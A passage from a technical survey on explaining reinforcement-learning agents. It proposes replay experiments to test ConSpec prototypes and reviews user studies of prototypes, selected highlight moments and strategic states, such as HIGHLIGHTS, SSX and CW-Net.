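4. Replay with a block. Whenever the next action would raise the score above 0.6, the agent takes its next most likely action that doesn't.
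5. Replay from the same point without the block, but override the same number of actions at random later steps.

The effect of the prototype is the success rate with random overrides minus the success rate with the block. Both kinds of replay start from the same state, so they leave the agent the same amount of time and the same later decisions, which avoids the problem Shah describes. The unchanged replays show how much harm the random overrides do by themselves. With 50 episodes and 16 replays of each kind per episode, an effect as large as losing the only key would be easy to detect, but the episodes, not the 800 replays, should count as the independent cases.

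The match score defines this block, so nobody has to interpret the prototype first. But if the prototype matches "outside the first room with the key gone", the block might make the agent fail just by trapping it in the room. A second version should therefore let the agent move freely and only prevent it from picking up the key. If the agent fails in the first version but not in the second, the prototype marks something the agent needs, but interpreting it as "taking the key" was wrong.

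Blocking the key still can't separate it from a by-product, such as a lamp that lights up whenever the agent takes it. For this, the experimenter has to change the lamp and the key independently:

| Change | Can the agent open the door? | Score of a key prototype | Score of a lamp prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the key, but the lamp stays dark | Yes | High | Low |
| The lamp lights up, but the agent has no key | No | Low | High |

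In OrangeTree, the equivalent would be to swap the flat object in the agent's hands for a spiky one of the same colour. Replays could also test the decisions that RMSWeb picks out.

The experimenter should test every prototype, not just those that look convincing, because there are usually more prototypes than critical steps. If blocking a prototype has no effect, the prototype may be irrelevant or may represent one of several routes to the same outcome, so the experimenter should also block prototypes in pairs.

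These interventions override the policy, so they don't show what it responds to. To find out, the experimenter has to hide, move or repaint the key just before the match and let the agent choose its action. If this changes the agent's action probabilities more than a similar change to an irrelevant object does, the policy responds to the key. An agent that follows a memorised route would keep the same action probabilities, even though blocking the key would still make it fail.

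If an agent fails when a step is blocked, that doesn't prove the task requires the step. The agent may know only one way to succeed, as when ConSpec has trained it to use key A although key B would also open the door. Researchers can check this by keeping the step blocked and training the policy further, with enough exploration to find other routes. If the agent learns to succeed again, the original policy depended on the step the prototype marked, but the task doesn't require it.

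## Studies with people: do prototypes and selected moments help users predict an agent?

Replays can show that an agent fails without the key, but it takes a study with people to find out whether seeing a prototype of taking the key helps them predict what the agent will do.

### What a user study can measure

| Measure | A question about the key-to-door agent | What the answer is compared with |
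|---|---|---|
| Predicting an action | Which way will it move next? | The action the policy takes |
| Foreseeing failure | Will it get through the door from here? | The outcome when the policy runs on |
| Calibrated trust | How far would you rely on it in this room? | How often the agent succeeds in that room |
| Task performance | When would you take over the controls? | The result that person and agent achieve together |

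*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used the first measure. Each participant studied a summary of a policy in a grid world or an HIV simulator, then chose from a list the action they expected in states that the summary left out. The two algorithms that selected the summaries were based on different assumptions about how people generalise. One assumption was that people copy what the agent did in similar states, and the other was that they work out the agent's goal from its actions.

 

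The two assumptions can lead to different predictions from the same prototype. Suppose a recording shows the agent fetching a key from the left corner. Someone who copies will expect the agent to go left again, while someone who infers a goal will expect it to go wherever the key is. Their answers differ only if the key moves, so a study that always leaves it in the left corner can't be used to determine whether people copied or inferred a goal.

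Some prediction tasks mainly test whether people can follow instructions. In the study design of *ReShap* (2026), participants receive an Atari game state and an interpretable policy, and work out by hand which action the policy selects. People could do the same with ProtoX by multiplying similarities by weights, without understanding why the agent should jump when it reaches a pipe. Success on such a task shows that people can read the explanation, but not that they could predict the agent without it.

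In the same design, people watch pairs of clips, one of the original policy and one of the interpretable policy, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. These ratings show whether trust is well calibrated only when they are compared with the agent's actual performance. Suppose an agent nearly always succeeds in one room and nearly always fails in another. A person who rates it 3 in both rooms has the same average trust as one who rates it 5 in the first and 1 in the second, but only the second person knows when to rely on it.

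Reported satisfaction is even weaker evidence, because people who have misunderstood an explanation may still find it clear. Even people who understand a system better may not predict it better. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) describes an experiment with 69 participants, some of whom used an explanation interface redesigned for different problem-solving styles. Those participants engaged more with the explanations and had significantly better mental models of the system, but their predictions were no more accurate than the other participants' predictions.

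### Drivers, race cars and action prototypes

Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net, the wrapper that chooses actions by comparing states with human-chosen examples, against standard explanation methods and an unexplained agent. With PW-Net, people's trust was better calibrated and they performed better at their task. The comparison with other explanations matters because any explanation may make people look more carefully. People picked PW-Net's examples to illustrate familiar ideas such as "right turn", so the result doesn't show that learned prototypes would help as much.

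Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study with prototypes that their algorithm selects automatically. Two groups of 25 people saw the car's current state in 20 scenes from the CarRacing game and rated on a five-point scale whether it would drive safely. One group also saw the prototypes, while the other instead read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

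Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, where the car drove safely, and the two groups gave these scenes about the same ratings. The other ten came from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, where the car failed. The group without prototypes tended to overestimate safety in these scenes, while the group with prototypes rated them more accurately. The prototypes did not raise people's overall reported confidence. This is reassuring because more confidence would have been a mistake in half of the scenes.

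Vamshi and Yang plot these differences but give no effect size or significance test. The choice of scenes also makes it unclear what participants had learned. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so participants could have predicted every outcome by distrusting anything that didn't look like the prototypes. That rule is useful for a driver, but a person can apply it without knowing how the car chooses its actions. Adding unfamiliar scenes that the car handles well, and familiar ones where it crashes, would show whether people can do more than recognise an unusual road. A third group shown random training frames would show whether the choice of prototypes mattered.

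Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They rated automatic and human-chosen examples about equally for accelerating and slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. These ratings measure how well a picture fits people's idea of an action such as braking, so the highest-rated picture may not show the most typical situation in which this car brakes.

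A more realistic study, published in *Nature* in September 2026, tested CW-Net, a network that uses named concepts such as "close to cyclist" instead of example states. Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the company Motional inserted CW-Net into the planning network of a self-driving car, as MIT News describes in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. CW-Net translates the planning network's internal signals into concepts, which the last part of the planning network has to use to plan the car's path.

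On a private track, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist. The explanations showed that the planner had not detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. An emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. The driver had predicted the stop correctly but for the wrong reason, like someone who thinks an agent is heading for a key when it is following a memorised route. Knowing the real reason, the driver could slow down or take over earlier.

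CW-Net also significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies that used driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. These studies give stronger evidence than a racing game that an explanation can help people predict what a car will do. But CW-Net learned its concepts from 130 million labelled scenes, while ConSpec has only a label for success or failure, and people have to find the concept themselves.

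### Choosing which moments to show

Other researchers leave the agent's network unchanged and choose a few moments for people to watch. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects moments where the agent estimates a large difference in value between its best and worst actions.

If Pac-Man stands next to a ghost, the best action may be worth 100 points and the worst −50, a difference of 150. In an empty corridor, the values may be 100 and 97, a difference of 3. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore show a clip of the encounter with the ghost.

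*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarises the user study of HIGHLIGHTS, a method for choosing clips of an agent's behaviour. People watched clips of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training, and the clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS helped them more than other clips did to judge which agent was better. In a study published by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues in 2018, people saw what two Pong policies, one trained for much longer than the other, did in "critical states". This helped them recognise the better policy.

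These studies therefore support using selected moments to judge an agent's skill. Someone may see that one Pac-Man agent escapes ghosts better than another and still be unable to predict which way either will turn at the next junction. The selection also depends on the agent's estimates of each action's value. If an agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous, it may value all actions beside a ghost about equally, and the summary will leave out the moments that would reveal this fault.

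*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS with moments drawn at random from the agent's episodes, a control that most of the intervention studies lacked. In each group, some participants also saw a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected. This design can separate the benefit of choosing the right moment from the benefit of explaining it, but only imperfectly, because participants without the breakdown watched videos, with ten states before and after the chosen one, while those with it saw only still images.

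People watching a fixed set of clips can't follow up on questions that occur to them. The ASQ-IT system lets them query an agent's behaviour and see matching clips. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares it with HIGHLIGHTS in a task where people look for faults in an agent that drives on a highway. Finding a fault is a more demanding test than rating a clip, because a person has to form a suspicion and check it. Someone viewing ConSpec's exemplars might also want to search for episodes in which the agent left the first room without the key.

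### Strategic states as intermediate goals

Showing where a decision matters is different from showing where the agent is heading. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, set out to find states that serve as intermediate goals. Their method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), works as follows:

1. It estimates how likely the policy is to move from each state to each other state, and finds the likeliest path between every pair. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its likelihood, so two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 form a path with a likelihood of 0.72.
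2. It groups states into clusters. States connected by likely paths tend to end up together, and a state also tends to join a cluster if many paths out of that cluster run through it.
3. Within each cluster, it picks one or more *strategic states* that lie on many of the paths leading out, while avoiding states that are close to one another.

For the second and third steps, SSX uses the count

C(s, Φ) = number of likeliest paths that start in cluster Φ, end outside it and pass through state s

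The count leaves out paths that start at s. Suppose a cluster is a room with ten cells, one of them a doorway, and 30 cells lie outside. If the doorway is the only way out, all paths from the other nine cells to the 30 outside pass through it, so its count is 9 × 30 = 270. A corner cell on none of these paths has a count of 0. In a grid with four rooms, SSX recovered the rooms almost perfectly and picked the doorways as strategic states.

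Larger tasks have too many states to list, so SSX considers only those the agent can reach within a few moves. Luss and colleagues used a limit of six moves in a task with a key and a door. When the door was locked, the strategic states showed the agent looking for the key and then getting it. For another policy, trained with an unlocked door, the strategic states showed the agent looking for the door and going through it.

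These results look like ConSpec's, but SSX gets them from the paths that a particular policy tends to take, not from comparing successes with failures. It can therefore find an intermediate goal that the task doesn't require, such as one of two equally good doorways. Older methods for finding bottlenecks often explore with random movements to help an agent learn, so they don't describe a trained policy.

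To test SSX on people, Luss and colleagues trained two agents in a small version of Pac-Man. One received rewards for eating food but not for catching the ghost, and the reverse was true of the other. Participants saw an explanation of one agent and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". They answered ten questions with SSX and ten with VIPER, which imitates a policy with a decision tree. To make VIPER's rules easier to read, Luss and colleagues added game boards that marked where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill could be.

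People with technical backgrounds submitted 37 responses, of which five were removed as probable duplicates. The remaining participants identified the agent's goal significantly more often with SSX (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" to fewer than 5% of the SSX questions and more than 25% of the VIPER questions. They also rated SSX higher for qualities such as completeness and satisfaction.

The difference in "Unclear" answers probably explains part of the difference in accuracy. If these answers counted as wrong, making people guess between the two goals would have made about half of those answers correct, raising VIPER's score by more than 12 percentage points and SSX's by less than 3. The study also did not compare SSX with randomly chosen game boards, which might show just as well that the food is disappearing. The result is good evidence that people recognise a goal more easily from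 states than from rules, but weaker evidence that SSX chooses the right states.

### What people make of prototypes in pictures

People first have to work out what each learned prototype stands for. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can do this in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. They showed 15 users the prototypes a network had learned for a class of everyday pictures, such as snowmobiles, and asked them to pick the class from a list of ten.

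Users named the right class 98% of the time with ProtoPNet but only 55% of the time with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. They did worse with ProtoTree because many of its prototypes do not belong to any one class. Yet users found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. Evidently, a few clear pictures are enough for users to identify the class. For snowmobiles, some of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed the whole vehicle and others only the background.

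People find it harder to judge how a network uses its prototypes than to name a class. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. With ProtoConcepts, they answered 62.1% correctly. ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with several pictures instead of one, which makes it easier to see what the cases have in common.

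People can also use prototypes to correct a network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, added a coloured square to the training pictures of 100 of 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The network learned prototypes that matched the squares. The researchers then asked 31 people to remove, as quickly as possible, every prototype that focused entirely on a square. After each removal, the program reweighted the remaining prototypes so that the network stayed accurate.

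On average, participants removed 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes to produce a corrected network, whose accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. So people without special training can spot an obvious fault and act on it. But the number removed varied widely (standard deviation 44.6), although everyone had the same network and instructions. Many people must therefore have removed far too many or far too few. This does not show in the accuracy because the program compensates for each removal.

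Donnelly and colleagues also tried the program themselves on a network that classifies skin lesions. They found ten of its 21 prototypes suspicious because they focused on areas outside the lesion or repeated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised the accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth. When they removed it anyway, the accuracy fell to 57.9%, which shows that a prototype can be essential to the network even if it seems irrelevant to a person.

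### What carries over to ConSpec

None of these studies used ConSpec, and it seems nobody has tested its prototypes on people. Sun and colleagues inspected the best-matching frames themselves. They knew the tasks and what a critical step should look like, so their interpretation doesn't show what a newcomer would see.

The image studies suggest that newcomers could often recognise a step such as picking up a flat object. ConSpec's frozen buffers hold up to 16 successes per prototype, so a person can compare many cases. Such comparison helped in the study of ProtoConcepts. If several of the eight prototypes were obscure, that might not matter as long as the others were clear. But people would probably disagree about the obscure ones, and some would dismiss an important prototype.

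Correcting a mistake would also be harder than with ProtoPNet, because deleting a ConSpec prototype after training leaves the policy unchanged. A person who notices that a prototype rewards slipping through a gap beside the door would have to delete the prototype and train the agent further. If the task itself still rewards using the gap, the agent may keep using it even after that training.

The findings of the Pac-Man study by Luss and colleagues should partly carry over to ConSpec's prototypes. If one agent is rewarded for eating and another for hunting, their successes differ, so their prototypes should differ too. People could then tell what each agent was rewarded for. But they might wrongly conclude that the hunting agent hunts well, because the exemplars would show successful hunts even if it caught the ghost in only 1% of its episodes.

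For the same reason, the results for HIGHLIGHTS don't apply here. An agent that opens the door in 1% of episodes and one that opens it in 99% can both fill a buffer with 16 successes, and their exemplars may look much the same. To judge the agents' skill, people would also need to know how often each succeeds.

Vamshi and Yang found that people got better at foreseeing failures, but this benefit is the least likely to carry over to ConSpec. Their prototypes represent the wrapped agent's actions, whereas ConSpec's can match a situation that the policy can't handle, as in the room with pink walls. People who saw the match there might predict the agent's behavior worse than people who were shown no explanation.

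A study could test this directly in the key-to-door and OrangeTree tasks. One group would see no explanation, another random frames from successful episodes, a third the best-matching frames from ConSpec's successes, and a fourth those frames together with the failures. All of them would answer questions of three kinds:

- Could any agent open the door without the key?
- If the key were in the other corner, where would this agent go first?
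- Will this agent reach the orange in the room with pink walls?

The rules of the task determine the correct answer to the first question, and running the policy gives the answers to the other two. The situations should include agents that follow a memorised route and rooms where a prototype matches but the agent fails. Otherwise, someone who believes that every agent heads for whatever the prototype shows would get full marks.

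With 20 questions per person and an accuracy of about 60%, chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The difference between two groups of 25 then has a standard error of about 3 points, so a true difference would have to be at least 6 points to be distinguishable from chance, and larger if people differ in ability. Giving participants different situations would also help by keeping a few unusually easy or misleading rooms from determining the result.
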